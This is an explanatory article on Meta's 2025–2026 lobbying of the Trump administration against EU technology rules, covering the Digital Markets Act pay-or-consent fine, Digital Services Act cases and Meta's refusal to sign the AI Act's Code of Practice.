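# Meta's 2025 appeal to the Trump administration against EU technology rules

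## What Meta said in early 2025 and how EU officials answered

In the first weeks of 2025, Meta's leaders said publicly that the European Union treated the company unfairly and that the US government should defend it. In the best-known statement, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told the Munich Security Conference on 16 February that Meta would raise discriminatory treatment with President Donald Trump, who had returned to office four weeks earlier. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's digital rules, had cases open against Meta and several other large platforms at the time.

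### The three EU laws

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies in stages. It sets duties according to risk, with separate rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 7% of their annual sales, or up to 3% for developers of advanced models, according to *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, Bloomberg, April 2025). A Code of Practice that those developers can use to show they comply was still in draft in early 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny from regulators.

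The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that places special duties on the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers. It took effect in March 2024. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated violations (Meyer, 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*, Fortune). Meta had a DMA case pending over its offer to EU users of a choice between paying for Facebook and Instagram without ads and accepting personalised ads.

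The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and its fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual sales. *Are tariffs Big Tech’s new tool against EU regulation?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank whose donors include Meta, says the DSA sets expectations for content moderation and transparency and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. The Commission was investigating Meta under the DSA for possibly failing to protect minors.

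All these ceilings are percentages of a company's sales, so they are very large for Meta. The company took in $48.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). A tenth of that is almost $5 billion, and the DMA ceiling is a tenth of a full year's sales. As of February 2025, the Commission had not yet fined Meta under any of the three newer laws. The more than €2 billion in EU penalties that Meta had incurred by then came under antitrust and data protection rules.

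### From the January video to the Munich panel

Kaplan, a Republican, worked in George W. Bush's White House, where he became deputy chief of staff for policy. He had earlier been a Marine artillery officer and a law clerk to Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia, according to his official Meta biography, *Joel Kaplan*. He joined Meta in 2011 to run its US policy team. In January 2025, just before Trump's return to office, he took over the top policy job from Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister. Hetzner (2025) wrote in *Zuckerberg's new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump* that Meta fired Clegg, but Dina (2026) wrote in *Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan will leave the company in 2027* only that Kaplan replaced him.

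Meta confirmed on 20 October 2026 that Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, will leave in 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. The company named no successor. *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) lists the executives who will take on more of the policy work, including Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, and C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer. Both have worked for a Trump administration, Mahoney as a trade official.

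Meta's appeal to Washington began on 7 January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a video about content moderation. Most of it concerned the United States, where Meta would drop its fact-checkers and let users attach explanatory notes to posts instead. Near the end, he promised to "work with President Trump to push back on governments around the world" and said that Meta could do this only with US support (full text in Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). He complained that Europe had more and more laws "institutionalizing censorship" and making it hard to build anything innovative, but he named no particular law. Kaplan made the same promise that day on the television programme Fox & Friends, also while discussing censorship.

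Three days later, Zuckerberg discussed the EU's fines on technology companies on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to Speak AI's *#2255*, a machine transcript of the interview, he put them at more than $30 billion over the last "10 or 20 years". He said they looked like an EU-wide policy for dealing with American technology, "almost like a tariff". He argued that by pursuing its technology companies at home, the US government had signalled to everyone else that they were free to do the same. If another country went after a different industry that Americans cared about, he said, the US government would probably find a way to put pressure on that country, and he thought it should do the same for technology. He also granted that Meta should be held accountable when it got something wrong. He asked for no specific measure in reply to the fines and left it to the government to decide how to deal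 with them.

On 30 January, Brookings saw the beginnings of a tariff strategy in these remarks, since they gave Trump, who is fond of tariffs, a reason to use them against EU digital law. This was a forecast, and it went further than anything Zuckerberg had said. Trump already objected to the EU's measures against technology companies, which he called "a form of taxation" at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. On Meta's earnings call at the end of January, Zuckerberg welcomed an administration that "will defend our values and interests abroad", Fortune reported.

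Kaplan brought AI into the complaint on 4 February, speaking by video link at Meta's own EU Innovation Day in Brussels. *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (Stieffatre, 2025) reported that he called the draft Code of Practice "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put unnecessary hurdles in the way of Western open-source models, which outside developers can download and build on. Meta would not sign the code as it stood. Eight industry lobbies had also objected to the draft, telling the Commission in January that it added requirements that the AI Act does not contain. Kaplan went further, saying that the United States now had an administration ready to defend its technology companies, and that "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience". Volpicelli and colleagues reported this remark in April, after the US government had itself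 written to the Commission against the code.

Twelve days later, Stephanie Flanders of Bloomberg moderated the Munich panel, "Falling Stars? Reviving European Competitiveness". Kaplan sat with Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg; Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry and co-leader of the German Greens; and Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right European People's Party and its group in the European Parliament. Two days before the panel, the US vice president, JD Vance, had attacked European governments in a speech at the conference and singled out EU rules on social media as a means of suppressing speech.

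The fullest account of what Kaplan said is a Bloomberg report, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *Meta 'won't shy' from calling Trump if EU digital rules target company*. His promise applied to cases where companies were "treated differently and in a way that is discriminatory against them", which he said "should be highlighted to that company's home government". Hetzner quotes his next sentence: "So I think we will do that with President Trump." Kaplan left it to the administration to decide whether a given EU fine was unfair and what to do about it. He also said that Meta wanted to "work within the confines of the laws that Europe has passed", and would always do so, while pointing out when it thought it had been treated unfairly.

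Kaplan's statement was much narrower than the version that circulated afterwards. "Punish our business again and we'll call President Trump" is Hetzner's paraphrase, and it leaves out both the condition and the pledge to obey the law. Still, the condition was loose, because Meta would judge when it had been met. Kaplan also spoke of enforcement that "goes beyond", but did not say beyond what, and he warned Europe against measuring the success of its rules by the number and size of its fines. Given that view, Meta would probably consider most of its own fines unfair.

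Kaplan does not name the AI Act or the DMA in either the Bloomberg or the Fortune report. His quoted remarks are about "these laws", fines and misinformation. Bloomberg's reporter added the background on the Code of Practice, including Meta's reluctance to sign it. The documented link between the AI rules and an approach to the US government is therefore the Brussels speech of 4 February. Accounts that say Kaplan threatened in Munich to take the AI Act to Trump confuse the two occasions.

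Meta's own summary of the panel, *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*, does not mention Trump, fines or discrimination. It says Kaplan spoke about the social and economic value of open-source AI, the need for the United States and the EU to foster it together, and the importance of Western nations winning the global AI race. Perhaps he spent most of his time on open-source AI and the press picked out the one newsworthy line. Or Meta may have preferred not to repeat that line under its own name, though Kaplan did not back away from it.

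### The discrimination argument and the EU's replies

Kaplan gave the argument at length in Rome, on a visit that included a meeting with Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. In Il Foglio's *Why Trump is betting on Meloni. Exclusive interview with Joel Kaplan* (2025), published on 28 February, he said that Europe had in a number of instances targeted US technology companies with "discriminatory or unfair taxes or regulatory enforcement or fines". He said these amounted to "non-tariff barriers", meaning rules and practices that hinder foreign sellers as a customs duty would. He thought that relations with the new administration would worsen if they continued, which would be "unfortunate". He also said that Trump reacts badly when he feels that US companies have been treated unfairly. Kaplan presented this as a description of the president, though European readers could reasonably have heard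 a warning in it. He said that Meta wanted to engage constructively with European leaders.

The complaint that the EU singles out American companies needs different evidence from the complaint that EU regulation is bad for Europe. Kaplan illustrated the second with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which an Italian partner helps to design and make. In the United States, a wearer could look at a monument and ask the built-in AI what it was. In Italy, the glasses could answer only ordinary chatbot questions because of what he called uncertainty over the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Meta's AI assistant had 700 million users worldwide and none in Europe, 16 months after its first launch. Google, Apple and Microsoft had also delayed AI products.

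If Kaplan's account is right, unclear rules were doing Europeans real harm, but this is not evidence of discrimination against American companies. The GDPR applies equally to European and American developers, and a rule that nobody can interpret with confidence delays any company with a product ready to launch. In early 2025, those companies were mostly American. The AI Act also did not cause the problem in his example.

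Zuckerberg's January video also claimed that EU law amounts to censorship. This complaint does not depend on discrimination either, since a law could restrict speech on every platform equally. The US government later pursued this complaint much further. Ifri (2026), a French international relations institute, describes how American criticism of Europe moved beyond protectionism and unfair treatment of US firms to alleged censorship and the EU's supposed lack of democratic legitimacy.

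EU officials' first responses to Meta, in January, were cautious. After the Rogan interview, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies offering services in the EU must comply with its laws, wherever they are based. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the rules on X without mentioning Zuckerberg, according to European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies. Other politicians wanted a firmer response. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, urging her "not to tremble" under American pressure. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the Commission should either apply its laws as firmly as possible or return that power to the member states.

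Virkkunen's best-known reply also came before Munich, although it can be mistaken for an answer to Kaplan. In the week before the panel, she told Politico that the EU's digital rules were "very fair" and "the same rules for everybody", whether American, European or Chinese. The Commission gave Hetzner no comment on Kaplan's remark before publication, and neither Hetzner's report nor Bloomberg's includes a response from Frieden, Brantner or Weber.

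Virkkunen's claim holds up well against the text of the laws, and there is some evidence for it from enforcement. Meyer points out that the Commission had also opened formal DSA proceedings against TikTok and AliExpress, both Chinese. He accepts that enforcement of the DSA and the DMA falls disproportionately on American companies, and thinks the most likely reason is that they dominate the European market.

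If a law puts its strictest duties on every platform above a certain size, and nine of the ten platforms that large are American, US firms carry nine-tenths of the burden even though the law treats all ten alike. Kaplan told Il Foglio that no European company founded in the last 50 years was worth more than $100 billion, while the United States had produced six worth more than $1 trillion. He meant this as a criticism of European regulation, but it is also a reason to expect that any rule for the very largest technology companies will mostly apply to American ones, regardless of who writes it or why.

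This does not fully refute Meta's case. Legislators know which companies exceed a threshold when they set it, so neutral wording cannot prove a neutral purpose. A trade official who measures a barrier by what it costs American exporters may not care about purpose at all. But Kaplan used the word "discriminatory" in Munich, and showing discrimination would take a comparison with a European or Chinese platform of similar size that did much the same thing and was treated more leniently. Neither he nor Zuckerberg offered one in these statements. The $30 billion figure is a total for technology companies over a vaguely stated period, so it does not show how the EU treated comparable firms from elsewhere or whether the companies had broken the law.

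The limited evidence of unequal treatment that winter suggests leniency toward American companies rather than discrimination against them. In January European Newsroom reported, from sources close to the matter, that von der Leyen's cabinet had frozen plans to fine Apple under the DMA for fear of damaging relations with the United States. The Commission had opened its investigation of TikTok in December, over allegations that Russia had used the platform to sway Romania's presidential election. This is weak evidence, because the sources are anonymous and the two cases are not alike, but if the report is accurate, Apple's nationality was delaying a fine.

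Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, addressed whether the EU would bargain over its rules in a Reuters interview published on 18 February, two days after the Munich panel. Responding to US pressure in general, she said the EU had to be flexible but could not "transact on human rights" and would not transact on its unity, democracy or values. She said her department would announce its DMA decisions on Meta and Apple in March as planned. Her colleagues sounded more accommodating. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had said the week before that the Commission would discuss "anything" to avert a trade war, and Virkkunen had promised to ease some of the reporting requirements in the AI code, which she attributed to Europe's own wish to cut red tape.

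## How Meta's complaint entered US trade policy and the Digital Markets Act case

A company that thinks a foreign regulator has wronged it can sue in the courts there or ask its home government to retaliate with tariffs. Section 301 of US trade law lets the government investigate foreign practices that it finds unfair and retaliate against them, including by targeting unrelated industries. A tariff over a decision about Facebook might fall on European cars or wine, giving their makers a reason to want the Commission to go easier on Facebook. But the company first has to persuade trade officials that the regulatory decision amounts to a trade barrier.

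### The February memorandum

On 21 February 2025, five days after the Munich panel, Trump set out a general policy on such complaints in a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*. He committed his administration to act when a foreign government's taxes or rules burden American companies in ways that are "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" to that government or to firms it favours. The first response he named was tariffs.

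The "or" in that test helps companies like Meta because a disproportionate burden is enough to meet it. Under the memorandum, officials do not need the comparison with a European or Chinese rival that Kaplan had left out. Trump also told them to consider regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of US companies, which describes almost any rule that makes a company change its product.

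The specific instructions mostly concerned taxes. The US Trade Representative had to decide whether to renew Section 301 investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Trump's first administration had opened the investigations in 2019 and 2020. Digital services taxes are national taxes on the revenue of large digital companies, and the EU itself does not have one.

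On regulation, Trump ordered officials to identify foreign practices that hurt American companies and recommend responses. They also had to investigate whether any practice in the EU or the United Kingdom pushed American companies to moderate content or undermine free speech. That description fits the DSA, although the memorandum names neither the DSA nor the DMA. The Trade Representative had to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and rules that "disproportionately harm" them. This gave companies a formal way to make the kind of appeal Kaplan had promised in Munich.

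There is no public evidence that Meta influenced the memorandum. It names no company, and it builds on five-year-old tax investigations and a trade review that Trump ordered on 20 January, his first day back in office. Some of the grievances it lists are not Meta's, such as foreign laws that make American streaming services pay for local productions. Officials had probably started on it before Kaplan spoke, because five days would be very quick for a document that assigns work to three departments. Meta's leaders had been making their case since early January and may have encouraged a policy that Trump already favoured, but several other companies may have done so too.

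### Meta's requests before the DMA decision

Zuckerberg had direct access to the president. He went to the White House in February and again in March 2025. In August, Griffin and Dlouhy of Bloomberg reported that he had made several visits to the White House and Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort, and that he and Trump had repeatedly discussed AI and European regulation of large technology companies. They did not say what Zuckerberg asked for at the earlier meetings.

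Meta also made written requests to the White House, which took public comments on a planned AI Action Plan between 6 February and 15 March. The consultation's official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, gives access to 10,068 of them. Meta gave its own submission to the newsletter Platformer. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta mostly argued for open-source models and against export controls on them, saying the controls would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. The requests Platformer describes concern American policy, not EU rules, but its account covers only the main demands, so the submission may include a passing complaint about Europe.

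The clearest evidence of a specific request about the EU is a Wall Street Journal article from 1 April. *Zuckerberg Tries to Enlist Trump in Fight Against Meta EU Ruling* (Schechner and Mackrael, 2025) reported that Meta executives had in recent weeks pressed US trade officials to fight the DMA decision that the company expected, and called this "one of Zuckerberg's first specific asks" of the new administration. People familiar with the conversations said that Meta wanted an aggressive US response and hoped it would lead the Commission to weaken the company's compliance requirements. The administration was preparing to announce a large package of tariffs that week.

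These sources are anonymous, but the part of Meta's reply that Baio quotes in *Mark Zuckerberg asks for favor from Trump to help protect Meta* does not dispute them. A spokesperson said that the case was "not just about fines" and that the Commission wanted to handicap American businesses while sparing Chinese and European rivals. The Commission repeated that it enforces its laws equally. According to Baio, Meta feared that the Commission would make it sell fewer personalised ads or display the option of less personalised ads more prominently. Unlike a fine, which is paid once, such changes would reduce Meta's advertising income every year.

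### The pay-or-consent case

Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine their personal data from different services. Users who refuse must still get a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service. Meta introduced its pay-or-consent offer in November 2023, shortly before this duty took effect, and treated a user's choice of the free version as consent. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*, a legal analysis of the case, puts the price of the paid version at €9.99 a month. It adds that the Irish data protection authority had already rejected Meta's other legal grounds for using the data, leaving only consent.

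The Commission objected that Facebook users who did not pay had no alternative to full personalisation that used less of their data. It opened an investigation in March 2024 and sent Meta its preliminary findings that July. In November 2024 Meta added a free option with "less personalised ads", where full-screen ad breaks could interrupt browsing.

Ribera had promised a decision for March 2025, but it came on 23 April. Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) places the delay "amid an escalating trans-Atlantic trade war", though the timing does not establish the cause. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) announced fines of €200 million for Meta and €500 million for Apple, the first under the law. Meta's fine covered only March to November 2024, when users had just the two original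 options. The Commission was still assessing the newer version.

Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a breach lasts. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the Commission had told Apple which restrictions to remove, but its announcement contained no such order for Meta because Meta had already replaced the version that broke the law. On this reading, the Commission would need a further decision to make Meta change anything. Meta could therefore still negotiate over how its free service would have to work, which was the question that mattered most to it.

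In a response Meta published the same day, Kaplan said that by forcing Meta to change its business model, the Commission "effectively imposes a multi-billion-dollar tariff on Meta" and makes it offer a worse service. Zuckerberg had compared EU fines to tariffs in January, and Kaplan extended the comparison to lost advertising revenue. It fits less well there, because a tariff is a tax that a government collects, and the EU would collect nothing from ads that Meta did not sell. Kaplan gave no calculation for the multi-billion-dollar figure. Still, the word "tariff" suited an appeal to an administration that answers tariffs with tariffs. He also said that Chinese and European companies could operate under different standards, but the DMA's gatekeepers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, which is based in Amsterdam.

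The White House took Meta's side within hours. *US calls EU fines on Apple and Meta 'economic extortion'* (Holland and Singh, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion" that the United States would not tolerate, and who said the government would treat rules aimed at American companies as "barriers to trade". AFP's report, *White House slams EU fines on Apple, Meta as ‘extortion’*, names the speaker as Brian Hughes of the National Security Council. The statement strongly supported Meta, in language that recalls the title of the February memorandum, but it announced no tariff or investigation in response to the fines.

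### Whether the Commission kept the fine low

Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so the maximum legal fine, 10% of revenue, was more than $16 billion. The actual fine was worth about $228 million, or 1.4% of the maximum. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission has wide discretion to set fines below the maximum. The Commission said it had considered the gravity and duration of the breach and the fact that these were the first decisions under the DMA.

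Reuters' *EU Set To Limit Apple And Meta Fines* (2025) cited a March Financial Times report that the EU would limit the fines to avoid angering Trump. After the decision, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ cited unnamed sources who attributed the modest fines to the short period of the breaches, a preference for compliance over punishment, and a wish to avoid retaliation.

The Financial Times prediction deserves some weight because it came true. It is harder to say how much politics reduced the fine, since the breach lasted only eight months and a regulator might well start gently with a new law. Akkoc (2025), in *Apple and Meta hit with over $750 million in fines*, notes that Apple had paid far more, €1.8 billion, for similar App Store offences a year earlier. That case fell under different rules and covered almost ten years of conduct. Fear of retaliation probably played some part, according to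 anonymous officials, but the fine would probably have been far below 10% even without it.

### Meta's appeal and the changes to its ads

Meta made only limited changes in June 2025, and the Commission warned it of possible daily fines, according to RTÉ. Crofts (2025), in *Meta goes to EU court to challenge ‘pay or consent’ fine*, reported that Meta challenged the fine on 7 July at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices* quotes the company calling the decision "both incorrect and unlawful". MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) summarises Meta's grounds, which include claims that the Commission misjudged the paid option, ignored the views of data protection authorities and denied Meta access to information.

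Meta's best argument relies on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court accepted that a company might offer a paid alternative to users who refuse consent. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, Meta did build its model on that passage, and the Commission's reasoning fits a later opinion by the EU's data protection board better than it fits the judgment. The board had concluded that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if the only other choice is to pay. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

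Meta has won a smaller DMA case without help from the US government. On the day of the fine, the Commission granted Meta's year-old request to remove Facebook Marketplace from the services the DMA covers, because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's original listing but upheld Messenger's, according to SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026). Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) calls the ruling largely procedural, since the Commission had already removed Marketplace.

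The dispute over ads moved towards a settlement in December 2025. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the European Commission welcomed Meta's commitment to let users choose between fully personalised ads and ads based on less of their data. Meta introduced the new choice screens in January 2026, and the Commission planned to gather evidence on how people used them.

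Consumer groups are not satisfied. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, credits Meta with removing a misleading "all set" screen that probably led many people to stop before they reached the less personalised option. But users still see that option only after choosing between paying and seeing ads. It also still comes with ad breaks, which BEUC says are not inherently linked to using less data. Fully personalised ads are also likely to be preselected for people who never changed the earlier setting. In March 2026, BEUC asked the Commission to impose periodic penalties.

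If BEUC is right, Meta offers the less personalised option in a place and form that will probably attract few users, and so has kept much of what it reportedly hoped American pressure would protect. That does not show that the pressure worked, because Meta had offered a version of this option before Trump took office, and the Commission often reaches compromises with companies after long negotiations.

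### Digital taxes, the joint statement and the December threats

In a joint statement on trade published on 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. Both subjects had appeared in the February memorandum. The EU conceded little on either, since it charged no such fees or duties, and the statement contained no promise to change the DMA or the DSA.

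Zuckerberg visited Trump at about the same time. According to one of Griffin and Dlouhy's sources, they discussed digital services taxes and what both men regard as regulatory overreach in Europe. On 25 August Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and limits on American semiconductor exports against countries that kept digital taxes or related rules. He said those taxes and rules gave "a complete pass" to China's largest technology companies. Meta confirmed the meeting but said Zuckerberg had gone to discuss the company's "domestic infrastructure investments and advancing American tech leadership abroad". The second phrase could easily include foreign taxes, but Meta did not mention them.

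The timing suggests that the conversation may have influenced the threat, and no other reported conversation matches a presidential threat as closely. But Trump had fought these taxes since 2019, and the conversation may have affected when he spoke more than what he thought. The threat was also a poor way to put pressure on the European Commission, which cannot repeal the digital taxes that France, Italy, Austria and Spain each set for themselves.

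Pressure has worked better against individual governments. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* lists India, New Zealand and Canada among the countries that dropped digital taxes in 2025, and credits the February memorandum. The link is clearest for Canada, which gave up its tax during trade talks with the United States. None of the three is in the EU. The article also acknowledges that many of Trump's actions helped all the big platforms, and that he had not made the Federal Trade Commission drop its antitrust case against Meta.

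In December 2025 the administration went further, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among others, if the EU continued what the office called discriminatory measures. A week later the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech: Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four leaders of organisations that work against online hate and disinformation. Meta had complained of both discrimination and censorship, but these steps followed the fine on X.

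### Enforcement and Meta's ties to Washington in late 2026

EU enforcement against Meta has continued. On 30 November 2026 the Commission ruled out one possible DSA fine by accepting binding commitments from the company (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal posts and to contest the removal of legal ones. Reporting a post will take two clicks, down from the 11 to 20 the Commission had counted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. She notes that TikTok settled a DSA case over advertising in the same way in December 2025 and still faces charges over children's privacy.

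Three days after that settlement, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to protect users from scam advertisements, millions of which had produced billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now reply, and the Commission could fine it if it confirms its findings. Two other DSA complaints remain open, one about researchers' access to data and one about design features that, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*, encourage addictive use, especially among children.

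The Commission has also acted on AI services. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes an order requiring Meta to restore other companies' AI assistants to WhatsApp on the earlier terms. Meta had first banned these assistants and then charged the companies fees. Unlike the DSA findings, the order takes effect while the investigation continues, for up to three years.

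In Washington, Meta has hired more people who know the administration. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* (Rudl, 2026) lists Patrick Trueman, who worked on a Trump campaign and has joined the lobbying office, and Josh Raffel, a White House official in Trump's first term. Trump publicly praised Powell McCormick's appointment as Meta's president. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, was deputy US Trade Representative, in the office that handles Section 301 cases and companies' reports of foreign barriers. That experience would be useful in a dispute with the EU, but Powell McCormick's main job is to build and finance data centres. Meta has also recruited Democrats, including Brian Rice, a former aide to John Kerry, as its head of US policy.

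Meta's good relations with the administration have limits. In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI models for security review, and a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company expected to sign an agreement soon, according to The Next Web (2026).

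## The dispute over the EU's code of practice for AI models

Unlike the DMA case, which concerned Meta's advertising business, the Code of Practice affects every large AI developer that offers models in Europe. Meta, Google and several industry lobbies all objected to the drafts, so it is harder to tell whose complaint the US government took up when it wrote to the Commission opposing the code in April 2025.

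### How the code works

The AI Act sets out the duties of developers of general-purpose models in broad terms. It requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, for example, but says little about what the policy must contain. The code fills in such details. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission in September 2024 wrote it with feedback from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*.

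The code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, companies agree not to train on pirated material and to respect creators' requests to leave their work out, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* explains. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took almost four times as many.

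The threshold matters for Meta's complaint about open-source models. The AI Act exempts these models from some of the documentation duties, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In early 2025 Meta was giving away its most powerful models, so the exemption did little for them.

The Commission says that signing the code gives a developer less paperwork and more legal certainty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must convince the AI Office that its own methods fulfil them.

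### What changed between the second draft and the final text

In February 2025, Kaplan called the code unworkable, referring to its second draft, from December 2024. A Google executive told Politico the same month that the draft's demands on copyright and third-party testing went too far, as Volpicelli and colleagues reported.

On copyright, under the second draft, developers were to make reasonable checks on datasets they obtained from others. Such checks are difficult because a dataset may draw on millions of websites and its buyer may have no record of which owners had opted out. The third draft, in March 2025, reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's web crawler had obeyed the sites' opt-out instructions. The final text of 10 July dropped the measure. Its rules on lawful access and opt-outs cover only crawling that developers do themselves or commission. Developers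 still need a copyright policy under the AI Act.

Google gained less on testing. The second draft called for independent experts to assess the most advanced models, including before release. The final text still requires outside evaluation unless the developer shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators.

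The drafters also narrowed the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made assessing it optional. The final list has four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers, but they have more freedom to decide which of these to assess fully.

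The drafters made a smaller concession to Kaplan's complaint about open-source models. Most signatories have to forbid copyright-infringing uses in their terms of use, but developers of open-source models can instead warn users against them in the documentation. The safety chapter still applies to open models above the systemic-risk threshold. The drafters probably could not have changed that, because the AI Act itself excludes those models from its open-source exemption.

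### The US Mission's letter

In April 2025 the US government's Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the code in its current form. The letter is not public, but one person familiar with it told Volpicelli and colleagues that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about both the code and the AI Act as a whole. The US government also offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, but the account of its contents comes from anonymous sources.

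The general complaint in both the letter and Kaplan's February speech is that the code is too burdensome for developers. Both also objected to the code as it then stood, which left room for a revised version. They are less similar beyond that, because the published account of the letter doesn't mention open-source models. An objection to excessive burdens could equally have come from Google or the eight lobbies that had complained in January.

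The letter came about ten weeks after Kaplan promised to keep the administration informed. Meta probably raised the code with US officials during that time, but no public record or press report shows that it asked for the letter. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal did report a specific request from Meta over the DMA decision.

### Meta's refusal and the other developers' choices

Meta rejected the final text on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan also said that Meta shared the concerns of European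 businesses that had asked for more time to comply, and that the code would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe. His statement did not mention Trump or the US government.

The second reason has some basis. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate and test them, but its articles do not require outside evaluators. The code normally does, so a company could fairly call that an addition. The copyright chapter is a weaker example, because the AI Act itself requires a policy that respects opt-outs. Some added detail is also unavoidable in a document meant to explain how to follow a general law.

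The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to assess because Kaplan did not say which provisions he meant. A company might worry that regulators would hold it to commitments in the code that the law does not require. But a company that does not sign also faces uncertainty, since it cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept its own methods of complying. Perhaps Meta preferred that risk because it could then argue from the text of the AI Act alone.

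The Commission did not offer to reopen the code. A spokesperson told Politico that the code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and that companies using other methods might face closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. The legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned.

Most of Meta's main competitors signed the code. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed before Meta refused, and OpenAI had by then announced that it would. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google also signed the whole code, although Google warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

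Google and OpenAI compete with Meta at the same scale and accepted the code, which weakens the claim that it was unworkable for American companies. They may still have disliked it, since a company can sign rules it considers excessive because refusing could bring closer scrutiny. Google's statement seems to fit this explanation.

### How much American pressure changed the code

An official in the AI Office told Kroet in May 2025 that US companies' attitude to the code had not changed with the administration. The official said they were "very proactive" and did not seem to be pulling back. An official responsible for the code had an interest in saying so, but most of the large American developers signed it that summer, which supports the claim in their case. The claim is little evidence of whether the US government's pressure affected the Commission.

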